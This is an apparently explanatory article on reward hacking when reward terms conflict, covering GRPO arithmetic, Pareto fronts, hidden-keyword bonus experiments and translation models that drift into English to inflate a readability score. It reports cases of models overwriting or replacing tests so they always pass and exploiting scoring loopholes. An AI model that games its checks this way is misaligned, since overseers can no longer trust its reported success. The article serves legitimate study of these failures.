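# Reward hacking when two parts of a reward conflict, such as being concise and answering every part

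## Rewards made of several terms, and what happens when they conflict

Reward hacking is earning a high measured reward in a way that defeats what the reward's designer intended. It occurs in reinforcement learning, where a system tries things, receives a numerical reward for each attempt, and shifts towards whatever earned higher rewards. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household robot rewarded for reducing visible clutter. The owner wants everything put back where it belongs, but the robot can score just as well by stuffing things into the nearest cupboard.

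Developers also train language models this way, and the reward for a response is often the sum of several scores, called reward terms, such as one for correctness and one for brevity. On some prompts, no response can get full marks on every term, so the terms are incompatible. Brevity and completeness can conflict like this, and Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) lists the pair among its suggested experiments under the name "compositional hacks". A compositional hack is a reward hack that comes from the combination of terms rather than from any single term.

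### How a score changes the model

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, choosing from a probability it gives to every possible next token. Training samples a complete response, called a rollout, scores it, and adjusts the model's parameters to make the tokens of well-scored responses more probable. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes the goal of training as raising the expected reward, which is the average score over all possible responses, weighted by how likely the model is to produce each one.

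The raw reward is a poor guide for a single update. A score of 0.7 may be excellent on a hard prompt and dismal on an easy one. Most methods therefore work with the advantage, which measures how much better or worse a response did than the model usually does on that prompt. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, gets the comparison from the model's other attempts. The model writes a group of responses to one prompt (64 of them in the DeepSeekMath experiments), and response *i* with reward R_i receives the advantage

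A_i = (R_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Every token in the response gets this same number. The update makes those tokens more probable if the number is positive and less probable if it is negative. Two mechanisms limit the change. A clipping rule removes the incentive to change a token's probability by more than a set ratio in one round, and a penalty grows as the model drifts from a reference copy of itself.

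The advantage depends only on how rewards differ within the group. When all the responses to a prompt earn the same reward, the numerator and the standard deviation are both zero. Implementations then set the advantage to zero or skip the group, so the model learns nothing from that prompt.

### The weighted sum

Designers use several terms because one score rarely covers everything they care about. A checker for mathematical answers, for example, does not detect that a response rambled for pages before reaching the right number. Designers usually combine terms in a weighted sum, multiplying each term by a fixed weight and adding the results. In *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with terms for accuracy, conciseness and clarity. One of their baselines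 gave accuracy a weight of 0.5 and the other two terms 0.25 each, another weighted all three equally, and a third gave accuracy 0.25 and the others 0.375 each. Shen and colleagues note that such weights have to be tuned by hand, and that the terms may still push the model in conflicting directions.

A term's influence on the total reward also depends on its range, not just its weight. In *GPDPO*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained models to call software tools using two equally weighted terms. The correctness term ran from −3 to 3, and the length term, which rewarded longer reasoning up to 512 words, ran from 0 to 1. In a plain sum, going from worst to best on correctness changes the total six times as much as going from worst to best on length.

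### A question with four parts

Suppose a question has four parts and each takes 30 words to answer. Let coverage be the share of parts answered, and let conciseness be one minus the number of words divided by 120. A reply that answers *k* parts then has coverage *k*/4 and conciseness 1 − *k*/4. Put weight *w* on coverage and 1 − *w* on conciseness, and the reward is

R(k) = w × k/4 + (1 − w) × (1 − k/4) = (1 − w) + (2w − 1) × k/4.

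| Parts answered | Words | Coverage | Conciseness | Reward, w = 0.4 | Reward, w = 0.5 | Reward, w = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 30 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 60 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 90 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 120 | 1 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

The reward is linear in *k*. If *w* is above one half, the reward increases with *k*, so the best reply answers all four parts. If *w* is below one half, the best reply is empty, and at exactly one half every reply earns the same reward. No value of *w* makes answering two parts score higher than both answering none and answering all four, so a designer cannot use the weights, even equal ones, to favor a reply of middling length.

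In GRPO, the weight *w* determines the direction of training but not its strength. The reward of a reply with *k* parts differs from the group's mean reward by (2*w* − 1)/4 times the gap between *k* and the group's average *k*. GRPO divides this difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which contains the same factor apart from its sign, so only the sign remains. For example, if four replies answer 1, 2, 2 and 3 parts, their advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41 whether *w* is 0.51 or 0.99. Some variants of GRPO leave out this division, so the factor remains, and a weight near one half would make training move more slowly towards the same end point.

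In a real run, the penalty for drifting from the reference model may stop the model before it reaches either end. Where it stops would then depend on the starting model's behavior and the strength of the penalty, so nobody would have chosen that point by setting *w*.

### The Pareto front and its dents

The example is a special case of a known limit on weighted sums. One response dominates another if it is at least as good on every term and better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of responses that no other response dominates, so raising one term always means lowering another. All five replies in the table are on the front. A reply that answers two parts in 90 words is not, because the 60-word reply has the same coverage and is shorter.

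If we plot coverage on one axis and conciseness on the other, choosing the highest weighted sum is like sliding a straight ruler in from the high-scoring corner, at a tilt set by the weights, until it touches a point. If the front bulges outwards, different tilts touch different points. If the front has a dent, the ruler rests on the rims of the dent and never reaches the bottom. If the front is straight, the ruler touches one end or the other, or lies flat along the whole line. Lu and colleagues make this argument formally, using the supporting hyperplane theorem. The textbook *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024) warns that weighted sums tend towards extreme solutions and are risky when nobody knows the shape of the front beforehand.

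A small change to the example can change the shape of the front, and with it which replies a weight can select. If two of the parts overlap, so that a two-part reply takes 48 words instead of 60 and the other replies stay the same, its conciseness rises to 0.6. The front then bulges at that reply, which wins for any *w* between about 0.44 and 0.55. If the reply instead takes 72 words, perhaps because the two parts need a sentence to connect them, its conciseness falls to 0.4. It is still on the front, since no other reply matches it on both terms, but no weight strictly between zero and one selects it.

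This limit comes from adding the terms, and other ways of combining them avoid it. One is Tchebycheff scalarisation, which *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) prefers to the weighted sum for steering what a system learns. It minimises the largest weighted shortfall of any term from its ideal value. In the original example, with equal weights, the two-part reply wins because it falls short by only 0.5 on each term, while an empty reply falls short by 1 on coverage and a full reply by 1 on conciseness. If coverage has three times the weight of conciseness, the three-part reply wins.

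Lu and colleagues consider dents especially serious for language models, because sampling makes the relation between a model's parameters and its scores highly non-linear, but this needs some qualification. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) analyses a general class of decision problems in which the system may choose at random, and finds that the achievable average scores form a convex shape, which has no dents because randomising fills them in. For example, a model that answers all four parts half the time and sends an empty reply the other half averages 0.5 on coverage and 0.5 on conciseness, the same as a model that always answers two parts. Anyone who looks only at the averages could therefore mistake all-or-nothing behaviour for moderation. Dents are a feature of single responses, and perhaps of the limited range of models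 that a given training run can reach.

### What counts as hacking

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. A policy is any rule for choosing actions, so a language model is a policy. Two reward functions are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if switching from one policy in the set to another can raise the first reward while lowering the second. In their example, a robot cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which are equally valuable to the owner. If the robot earns reward only for the attic and the bedroom, switching to a policy that earns more reward never leaves the owner worse off. If it earns reward only for the attic, switching from cleaning the other two rooms to cleaning just the attic raises its reward from 0 to 1 but halves the value to the owner.

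The definition is very strict. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all policies, including those that act at random, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them is constant. The proof works by mixing the best policy with the worst in varying proportions, which gives a continuous range of scores on each reward. Any other policy matches some mixture on the first reward and some mixture on the second. If those mixtures differ, a mixture halfway between them scores higher than the policy on one reward and lower on the other, so the pair is hackable.

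The definition is symmetric, so it also applies to two terms within one reward. Every step from *k* parts to *k* + 1 shows that coverage and conciseness are hackable with respect to each other, but this only restates that they conflict. Skalse and colleagues stress that hackability does not guarantee hacking. To decide whether a particular model has hacked its reward, we have to compare the total reward with what the designer wanted, and the four-part question allows three different outcomes.

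The model may settle on a trade-off the designer would accept. With *w* at 0.6, it answers all four parts in 120 words and earns nothing for conciseness. This is fine if those words are useful and the designer added the conciseness term only to discourage padding.

It may also abandon a term that the designer needed. With *w* at 0.4 the empty reply is optimal, and useless.

Training may also produce a response that scores well on both terms without serving either. Suppose a judge (a language model that scores responses) checks coverage and gives credit for any sentence that touches on a part. A reply with one vague ten-word sentence per part takes 40 words. It scores 1 on coverage and 0.67 on conciseness, well outside the line on which all the honest replies lie. It beats the full answer at every weight below 1 and the empty reply at every weight above one quarter, yet the reader learns nothing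 from it. Neither term alone would have produced this reply. Coverage alone scores it the same as the full answer, so there is no pressure to prefer it, and conciseness alone favours the empty reply. This makes it a compositional hack in the full sense. Tuning *w* does not help, because the vague reply loses only at weights low enough for the empty reply to win.

### When favouring one term is a hack

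Abandoning a term is the hardest of the three outcomes to classify. The empty reply earns the highest reward at *w* = 0.4, so one could say that the model correctly optimized the formula and the designer chose the wrong value for *w*.

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, sort faulty rewards into three kinds. A misweighted reward contains the right quantities but gives them the wrong relative importance. The other two kinds measure the wrong quantity (average traffic speed instead of commuting time) or measure the right quantity over too narrow a domain. They built nine faulty rewards for simulated traffic, epidemic policy, insulin dosing and an Atari game, and trained increasingly powerful systems on them. They counted a drop in the true reward for one of the four misweighted rewards and for four of the other five. In a separate test, though, longer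 training on the misweighted Atari reward also lowered the true reward. None of the systems was a language model, and nine rewards is a small sample. Still, the results suggest that systems often do well despite a wrong weight but seldom despite a wrong measure. In the four-part question, the empty reply comes from a wrong weight and the 40-word reply from a wrong measure of coverage.

When the Pareto front is straight, however, a wrong weight can do as much damage as a wrong measure, because even a tiny error that crosses the one-half mark moves the model to the opposite end of the front. The type of mistake therefore does not determine whether the result is a hack. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw et al., 2024) defines hacking by comparing the trained model with a base policy, such as the model before training. The proxy reward must correlate with the true reward as long as the system behaves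 like the base policy, which makes the proxy reasonable to optimise. Hacking occurs if optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than it was under the base policy.

If the designer's real preference in the example is coverage multiplied by conciseness, a reply that lacks either is worth nothing, and the best reply answers two parts, for a value of 0.25. Before training, the model answers one part half the time and two parts half the time, for an average true value of about 0.22. Within that range, more coverage increases both the true value and a reward with *w* = 0.6. Training on that reward leads the model to answer four parts, and the true value falls to zero. This counts as a hack, although the model only maximised the reward as written. If the designer had cared only about coverage, the same change in replies would have been an improvement.

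Whether trading one term for another counts as reward hacking depends on the designer's preference. A study of conflicting terms therefore needs evidence of that preference from outside the reward, such as a held-out measure (a measure of quality not included in the training reward). Without such evidence, researchers can't tell whether a rise in coverage and a fall in conciseness is reward hacking or the trade-off the designer wanted.

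### Constant and occasional conflict

Coverage and conciseness, as defined above, conflict on every question, since even a useful word lowers the conciseness score. Many real pairs of terms behave differently and may rise together on some responses but trade off on others. *CorrGRPO* (2026) includes this possibility in its account of training with several rewards. A conciseness term that gave full reward to any response below a word limit would conflict with coverage only on questions that need more words than the limit allows.

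Xu and colleagues identify conflicting responses within a group of rollouts by computing a separate advantage for each term and checking whether the signs differ. In the group whose replies answer 1, 2, 2 and 3 parts, the three-part reply has an advantage of +1.41 on coverage and −1.41 on conciseness, and the one-part reply has the reverse. An earlier method, GD²PO, drops such responses from the update. Here that would leave only the two replies with advantages of zero, so the group would provide no training signal. No reply in the group is better than another on one term without being worse on the other.

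On Xu and colleagues' tool-calling task, 88% of the responses that the filter dropped with two reward terms, and 87% with three, either beat another response in the group on every term where their scores differed or lost to one on every such term. The filter thus discarded comparisons in which the terms did not conflict. The "conflicting" label also depended on group size. When Xu and colleagues enlarged the group from 4 responses to 64, the label changed for 16% of the same fixed responses with two terms and 27% with three. Opposite signs in one group are therefore weak evidence that a prompt makes the terms incompatible, because incompatibility depends on all the possible responses, not just the few the model sampled.

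Sometimes an apparent trade-off disappears once better candidates are found. *Harmony Harness* (2026) searched for improved versions of the software that surrounds a model and runs it as an agent, scoring each version on two objectives. In the early rounds on one coding benchmark, there were two versions, each better than the other on one objective. By the last round, a single version was best on both.

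Occasional conflict still matters for training because GRPO normalises each prompt's group separately. The advantages are as large when the best and worst replies to a prompt differ by 0.02 in total reward as when they differ by 0.98. If two terms are incompatible on a tenth of the prompts, those prompts still produce full-size updates even when the terms nearly balance, and these updates change the same parameters that the model uses for the other prompts.

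## A hidden keyword reward against written instructions

The Prime Intellect post that suggested testing conciseness against completeness also reports a simpler experiment with two reward terms. A small language model earns reward for following explicit rules in a writing task. It also earns reward for using a particular word, such as "silver", that is unrelated to the task and never mentioned in the prompt. A program can check for the word, so it is clear whether and when the model has begun to exploit the reward.

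Prime Intellect, a company that hosts training runs, released the environments as backdoor-ifeval, after IFEval, a benchmark of writing instructions that a program can verify. One prompt asks for a short response about the benefits of exercise under nine rules. For example, the response must have exactly five sentences of 8 to 15 words each, without commas or capital letters, and must use "energy" at least twice. The visible score comes from these checks. The hidden score is 1 if the response contains the secret word and 0 if it does not. With a weight *w* on the hidden score,

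reward = (1 − w) × visible + w × hidden.

Nearly all the runs trained Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, a model with about a billion parameters, for 100 steps with a batch size of 128. One run took 30 minutes and cost $0.64. Prime Intellect does not give the value of *w*.

In most of these runs, a response can satisfy both reward terms. For example, five lower-case sentences about exercise can include "silver" without breaking any rule, and the word helps meet the rule that every sentence contain a word of at least five letters. The terms compete only over how much each one influences the training updates.

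### How the visible score affected the timing

Prime Intellect kept the prompts and the hidden reward fixed, and varied which rules counted towards the visible score and how to combine them.

| Visible score | Its value during training | Steps until half the responses contained the hidden word |
|---|---|---|
| All rules must be met | Stuck near 0 | 38 |
| Only the easiest rule counts | 1.0 from the start | 47 |
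| Meeting any one rule is enough | 1.0 from the start | 51 |
| Average over all rules | Rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average over seven rules | Rose from 0.72 to 0.90 | 77 |

Prime Intellect explains the order by competing gradients, where a gradient is the change in the model's parameters that would increase a reward term. Each update carries only a little information about which responses were better than their group's average. While the visible score separates good responses from bad ones, most of that information concerns the rules. Once all responses get full marks, or all get none, only the hidden word makes one response score higher than another.

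GRPO's division by the spread of rewards within the group could produce this effect. Suppose one response in a group of 16 contains "silver" and *w* is 0.1. If all 16 have the same visible score, the "silver" response gets an advantage of 3.87, as it would for any *w* above zero. If the visible scores instead vary with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the "silver" response has an average visible score, its advantage drops to about 1.0. The update then favours the word only about a quarter as strongly, even though the bonus is the same size.

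Without the division, the average push towards the word is the same in both groups, and the varying visible scores only add noise. Prime Intellect does not say whether its training included the division, so this explanation may fit its runs less well than the example suggests.

The results also only partly fit the account. The visible score had more room to improve with all the rules averaged, gaining 0.28 compared with 0.18 with seven rules. Competition should therefore have held the word back longer with all the rules averaged, but the word took over sooner, by 19 steps. Prime Intellect describes the seven-rule score as more attainable, but that score only started higher and did not end higher.

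Chance may explain some of this, because Prime Intellect reports one number per setting and no repeat runs. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) give a rough idea of how much such numbers vary. They trained models on programming problems with loopholes in the tests, 325 runs in all, and recorded the first step at which at least half the responses were hacks. They ran each of eight training recipes ten times on a 4-billion-parameter model. When they split each set of ten in half, the medians of the two halves differed by 24% on average. Single runs would vary more than medians of five. The task and models were different, but by this measure the gaps between 47, 51 and 58 steps mean little, while the gap between 38 and 77 is harder to explain by chance.

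The part of the account about unreachable rewards has better evidence. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) trained two models of 3 to 4 billion parameters on programming problems and let them overwrite the tests. Both models first tried to rewrite the tests and failed, then tried to solve the problems properly, and finally went back to the tests and replaced them with versions that always passed. The pattern held over five random seeds. Wu and Tang then limited how many correct solutions could contribute to each update, lowering the limit from 50 to 10. The lower the limit, the sooner both models returned to cheating. Giving the models easier problems kept one of them from cheating, but the other, which still solved fewer of them, cheated anyway.

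### Banning the letter "v"

In one variation, Prime Intellect made the two reward terms strictly incompatible by adding a rule that no word in the response may contain the letter "v". Any response containing "silver" breaks this rule. Prime Intellect reports that the word nevertheless spread more readily with the rule in place, but does not give the number of steps.

Its explanation is that so many English words contain a "v" that the model could seldom obey the rule, so the visible score stopped climbing and the hidden word became the only way to earn more. This makes sense if the visible score required every rule at once, since one unreachable rule would hold the whole score near zero. It is less convincing if the score was an average. Adding a tenth rule that every response breaks lowers the maximum score from 1 to 0.9, but the other nine rules still separate better responses from worse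 ones and keep nine tenths of the weight they had without it.

The ban might also fail for a simpler reason, because breaking a rule a second time doesn't lower the score any further. Suppose that one word in twenty contains a "v" and that a single such word fails the response. A 60-word response then avoids the letter only about 5% of the time. In the other 95%, adding "silver" leaves the visible score unchanged and still collects the bonus. Even if the response had obeyed the ban, and the visible score is an average over ten rules, adding the word subtracts (1 − *w*)/10 from the total reward and adds *w*, so the total rises whenever *w* is above 1/11. This explains why the ban would not stop the word, but not why the word would spread faster than before.

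Other evidence suggests that a hack normally develops more slowly when it conflicts with the task. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on a judge's score plus a bonus of 0.5 whenever a response had some irrelevant feature. They used an odds ratio to measure how each feature related to doing the task well. A ratio above 1 means the two tend to occur together, and a ratio below 1 means they tend not to. On instruction-following tasks, specific words had a ratio of 1.09 and the hack emerged at step 116. A particular format had a ratio of 0.86 and emerged at step 301, and self-praise had a ratio of 0.53 and emerged at step 478. The same ordering held for the three hacks that emerged on medical questions.

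The two findings are compatible if the ban on "v" had little effect on which responses scored well. When nearly all responses fail a rule with or without "silver", the word is hardly associated with failure. A reward term meant to restrain some behaviour works only on responses that would otherwise have satisfied it. A conciseness term could fail in the same way. If it gives full reward to any answer under 100 words and none to longer answers, and the model's answers already run to 150, further padding does not reduce the reward from that term. A term that penalises every word does not have this problem.

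### Rare words and the search for a hack

In a separate experiment, Prime Intellect dropped the rules, asked the model for a story about an ancient forest, and rewarded one hidden word per run. The words differed in how often the model used them before training.

| Hidden word | Share of responses before training | Steps until half the responses contained it |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.16% | More than 100 (47.7% at step 100) |
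| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |

Prime Intellect concludes that any hack can be amplified, however rare it is, and that each doubling of the baseline above about 1% saves three to five steps. The second claim has little support, because only three words have baselines above 1% and one of them was past the halfway mark before training began. The low baselines are also uncertain. The percentages match 1, 2, 3, 10, 50 and 535 responses out of 640, which is five batches of 128. If that is how Prime Intellect counted, the baseline for "Tuesday" comes from a single response.

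The claim that there is no lower limit needs a qualification too. Training can only reinforce what the model happens to produce, so in practice the length of the run sets a limit. If the batch size counts responses, a run of 100 steps samples 12,800 of them. A word with a baseline of 0.16% would appear about 20 times even if the model learned nothing, but a word with a baseline of one in a million would most likely never appear. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models an arithmetic puzzle and write access to the code that checked the answer, and only two learned to cheat from reinforcement learning alone. Wang and colleagues found that two of their eight combinations of bonus and task never produced a hack, which they attributed to how rarely the model produced the feature.

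How often a model hacks before training is an imperfect predictor of how soon hacking takes hold during training. Deng and colleagues found that a model with a higher initial hacking rate could take longer to reach the halfway mark than one with a lower rate. Sampling more responses per prompt made hacking appear earlier, as expected if finding the hack is the slow part.

The forest stories also show a side effect that neither reward term measured. Prime Intellect tracked other words too, and training for "Tuesday" changed how often nine of them appeared by over five percentage points each. "Iron" rose by 20 points and "seven" by 12, while "crystal" and "lantern" declined. The model had moved from fairy tales towards adventure stories, where a day of the week fits more easily. Training for "copper", which already suits a forest story, changed almost nothing else.

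### The variance peak

Prime Intellect also tracked how much the hidden score varied within each group of responses. The variance stayed near zero while "silver" was rare, rose steeply over roughly 20 steps, and collapsed once nearly every response contained the word. In every run where the model hacked the reward, the variance peaked within two steps of when the share of responses containing the word permanently passed 50%.

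Most of this follows from arithmetic. If a share *p* of responses contains the word, the variance of a yes-or-no score is *p*(1 − *p*), which is largest at one half. *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026) derives a similar result for GRPO, whose updates are largest when half the group succeeds. A peak near 50% therefore does not confirm the competing-gradients account. Prime Intellect partly concedes this by attributing the peak to the mathematics of advantages. The peak does show that the word spread within groups. If the word had taken over one prompt at a time, nearly all or almost none of the responses in each group would have contained "silver", and the variance within groups would have stayed low even at the halfway mark. The rise in variance is a more useful warning sign than the peak, because about half the responses already contain the word by the time of the peak.

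### Instructions that seemed to backfire

The last set of runs added a system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the task. One version told the model not to write about metals or metallic colours. Another allowed it to optimise for any scoring patterns.

| System prompt | Takeoff step, 1B model | Takeoff step, 3B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64 | 66 |
| Avoid metals and metallic colours | 41 | 53 |
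| May optimise for scoring patterns | 51 | None within 100 steps |

At both sizes, the model told to avoid metals started using "silver" soonest. Prime Intellect suggests that mentioning metals makes related words more probable, and that small models follow the "do not" less reliably than they pick up the topic. With permission to optimise, use of "silver" took off earlier in the smaller model but never took off in the larger one, which is a reason to be cautious about all of these differences.

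Research on forbidden words partly supports the suggestion. Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, asked a 7-billion-parameter model to complete 2,500 prompts without using the obvious word. In 27% of the cases where the model used the word anyway, the instruction had made it more probable. This happened most often with words the model was already unlikely to use, as "silver" is in a text about exercise. In most failures, however, the instruction did too little to suppress the word. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports that a concept the model has been told to avoid remains detectable in its internal activity, though less so than a concept the prompt merely mentions.

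Neither study involved reinforcement learning, and Rana's prompts named the forbidden word rather than its category. A direct test would take little compute and could be done by counting how often the untrained model uses "silver" under each system prompt. If the ban on metals raises that number, the forest stories would lead us to expect an earlier takeoff. Prime Intellect does not report this count.

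Prohibitions can reduce cheating during training. Khalifa and colleagues took a model that had learned to cheat from examples and added instructions not to modify the tests. Cheating fell below 20%, but the model also did less honest work. The share of puzzles it really solved dropped to zero with the stricter wording and settled near 40% with the milder one. Reducing the reward for detected cheating worked better, because honest performance recovered and kept improving.

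### Training dynamics or a badly specified reward?

Prime Intellect concludes from these runs that reward hacking is more a problem of training dynamics than of specification. The same flawed reward may or may not lead to hacking, depending on how much the model can still gain from the legitimate task.

The table of visible scores is weak support for this, because changing how the rules combine changes the reward itself. Deng and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by changing only the order of the problems and keeping the problems, the reward and the starting model the same. Four orderings chosen with the help of a simulator delayed hacking by 97% on average compared with four ordinary ones. Hacking started earlier with easy problems first than with many of the other orderings, possibly because the hard problems at the end left few correct solutions to compete with the hacks.

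However, training dynamics cannot fully explain even the effect of difficulty. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five models on puzzle games in which cheating was possible, and most of them cheated more as the games got harder. No training took place, so competition between gradients cannot have caused the increase.

The main objection to Prime Intellect's conclusion is that its reward includes a bonus for the word. In all five settings of the visible score, the hidden word was in half the responses before step 80. The setting affected when the model found the bonus, but only removing the bonus would have removed the incentive to find it. It is also debatable whether all of these runs show hacking. When the visible score averaged the rules, it rose from 0.67 to 0.95 as the word spread. If the designer wanted the model to follow the rules, training improved it apart from adding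 a stray word. *Correlated Proxies* counts a run as hacking only if the true reward ends up lower than before training, so on that assumption this run was not a hack.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a commercial case much like an arbitrary keyword reward. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. OpenAI traced the habit to a reward term meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality. In 76% of the datasets the company checked, that term scored responses with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than other responses to the same problem. The personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and two thirds of the "goblin" mentions, but mentions also increased during training on prompts without it. Although this spread is a matter of training dynamics, OpenAI largely fixed the problem by changing the reward specification. It removed the reward signal and also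 filtered creature words out of its training data.

These results support a narrower claim than Prime Intellect's. Reward hacking requires a flaw in the reward, and the training dynamics then affect whether the hack appears in a run of a given length and how soon. Changing the difficulty or order of tasks can delay the hack, which is useful if someone is watching for it and can stop the run, but it does not make the flawed reward safe to train on indefinitely.

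### The suggested experiments

Prime Intellect ended its post by offering free computing time to anyone who wanted to test other hypotheses on the same 1B model, and advised them to build in a gap between the reward and the true goal. It suggested studying rewards for formatting, rewards for agreeing with the user, and ways to predict a hack from the first 20 steps. It also listed "compositional hacks", with "being concise and answering all parts" as the example, but gave no formula, prompts or predicted result for it.

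The "silver" runs are not compositional hacks in the sense used here, because the hidden term alone would lead the model to use the word. Pairing conciseness with completeness would be a different kind of test, because both terms would be visible to the model and both would reward something the designer wants.

Other researchers have since worked on some related ideas. Deng and colleagues, who cite the post, fitted a simulator to ten runs of a smaller model. They used it to predict the median onset of hacking before training began, and were accurate to within 11% on average. Wang and colleagues tested a formatting bonus, but used only one bonus in each run. An early tester of Prime Intellect's programme used the keyword method to reproduce the goblin habit. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a run of the conciseness pair.

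## Readable text against faithful translation

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, studied two reward terms that a designer would want together, unlike the "silver" runs, where nobody wanted the hidden word for its own sake. They trained three models of about 3 billion parameters to translate English into Japanese, and rewarded each translation for accuracy and readability. BLEURT, a neural network that compares a translation with a human one, scored accuracy. jReadability, a formula for learners of Japanese, scored readability. The total reward was the unweighted sum of the two scores, which both lie roughly between 0 and 1.

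Neither score was enough to judge whether a trade-off was worthwhile, so Ichihara and colleagues also used a held-out measure. They had GPT-4o-mini compare each trained model's translations with those of the same model before training, considering both accuracy and readability. A win rate of 50% means no improvement.

They compared three training methods: ordinary GRPO; Dr. GRPO, a variant that does not divide by the standard deviation; and their own method, MO-GRPO, which normalises each reward term separately within the group before adding the terms together.

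| Model | Training | Accuracy | Readability | Win rate over untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarashina | None | 0.66 | 0.70 | 50% |
| | GRPO | 0.62 | 0.86 | 66.0% |
| | Dr. GRPO | 0.67 | 0.73 | 68.4% |
| | MO-GRPO | 0.69 | 0.76 | 76.8% |
| Qwen | None | 0.67 | 0.66 | 50% |
| | GRPO | 0.65 | 0.74 | 53.0% |
| | Dr. GRPO | 0.67 | 0.66 | 69.6% |
| | MO-GRPO | 0.67 | 0.67 | 88.8% |
| Llama | None | 0.65 | 0.67 | 50% |
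| | GRPO | 0.60 | 0.90 | 35.6% |
| | Dr. GRPO | 0.63 | 0.77 | 42.6% |
| | MO-GRPO | 0.66 | 0.69 | 68.8% |

GRPO raised readability and lowered accuracy in all three models, but only Llama ended up worse overall than it started. The judge preferred Sarashina and Qwen after GRPO to their untrained versions, so by this measure their gain in readability outweighed their loss of accuracy, though MO-GRPO did better.

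The win rates call for caution because MO-GRPO left both of Qwen's scores within 0.01 of their starting values, yet the judge preferred the trained model 88.8% of the time. Something neither score measures must explain that preference. Ichihara and colleagues collected no human ratings that could show what it was.

### English in place of Japanese

Llama's high readability score had a simple cause. In the example that Ichihara and colleagues print, the prompt asks for easily readable Japanese, and the model trained with GRPO replies with a simplified English sentence. It scores 0.99 on readability and 0.57 on accuracy. The model trained with MO-GRPO replies in Japanese and scores 0.40 and 0.69. (Its translation is not good either. It omits the statement that our lives have changed, and renders "working from home" with the Japanese loanword for homework.)

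The English reply's total reward is 1.56, and the Japanese reply's is 1.09. Accuracy would need almost five times the weight of readability for the Japanese reply to score higher.

The readability formula explains the 0.99. According to PyPI's *jReadability* page, the score is 11.724 minus points for long sentences and for the percentages of Japanese words of Chinese origin, native Japanese words, verbs and particles. The intended scale runs from 0.5 for very hard text to 6.5 for very easy text. If the software finds no Japanese words in a 14-word English sentence, only the sentence length lowers the score, to about 10.9. Ichihara and colleagues do not explain how they converted the scale to run from 0 to 1, but English would score near the top under any sensible conversion.

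The accuracy score did little to prevent this, because learned translation metrics tend to score text highly if its meaning is right, even when it is in the wrong language. *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET* (2024) reports that COMET, a metric similar to BLEURT, can score wrong-language output far above an empty reply or a random sentence in the right language. In *Mending the Holes* (2026), a model whose only reward was an accuracy score computed without a reference translation wrote in the wrong language 92% of the time. BLEURT, however, uses a reference, and Sarashina reached 0.70 when Ichihara and colleagues trained it on BLEURT alone, so accuracy by itself was a usable reward here.

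This makes the English reply partly a compositional hack. The readability term is faulty on its own, since it favours text with no Japanese in it. But a model rewarded only for readability could produce any short, easy text, whether or not it kept the meaning of the source. The accuracy term makes an English paraphrase score higher than an arbitrary English sentence.

The changes were smaller in larger models. GRPO raised the readability of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from 0.66 to 0.69 without lowering its accuracy. It raised the readability of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 0.89 to 0.92 but lowered its accuracy from 0.59 to 0.57. Before training, this Llama scored almost the same as the smaller Llama did after it had been hacking, so it may have been writing little Japanese from the start. MO-GRPO raised the larger Llama's accuracy to 0.62 and left its readability at 0.89.

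### Chinese, and a simple language check

Ichihara and colleagues repeated the experiment with Chinese, replacing jReadability with TRank, a readability model that covers many languages. Llama again produced text outside the target language, and this time they counted how often.

| Training of Llama | Non-Chinese output | Win rate | Non-Chinese output, with penalty | Win rate, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
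| None | 14.7% | 50% | 14.7% | 50% |
| GRPO | 68.7% | 33.2% | 1.2% | 71.5% |
| Dr. GRPO | 70.7% | 28.3% | 1.2% | 69.6% |
| MO-GRPO | 5.6% | 71.7% | 0.6% | 74.0% |

In the runs for the last two columns, a language detector checked each output, and the readability term heavily penalised anything that was not Chinese. With this check, GRPO did nearly as well as MO-GRPO. For Qwen, all three methods beat the untrained model on the Chinese task even without the check, with win rates of 53.9% for GRPO, 62.4% for Dr. GRPO and 68.1% for MO-GRPO.

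Llama's collapse therefore required both that the readability score could not detect the language and that it had too much influence on the summed reward. Fixing either fault raised the win rate above 70%. A designer who knows about the loophole can close it with a language detector, but changing the balance of the terms is more useful against loopholes that nobody has noticed yet.

### Spread as a hidden weight

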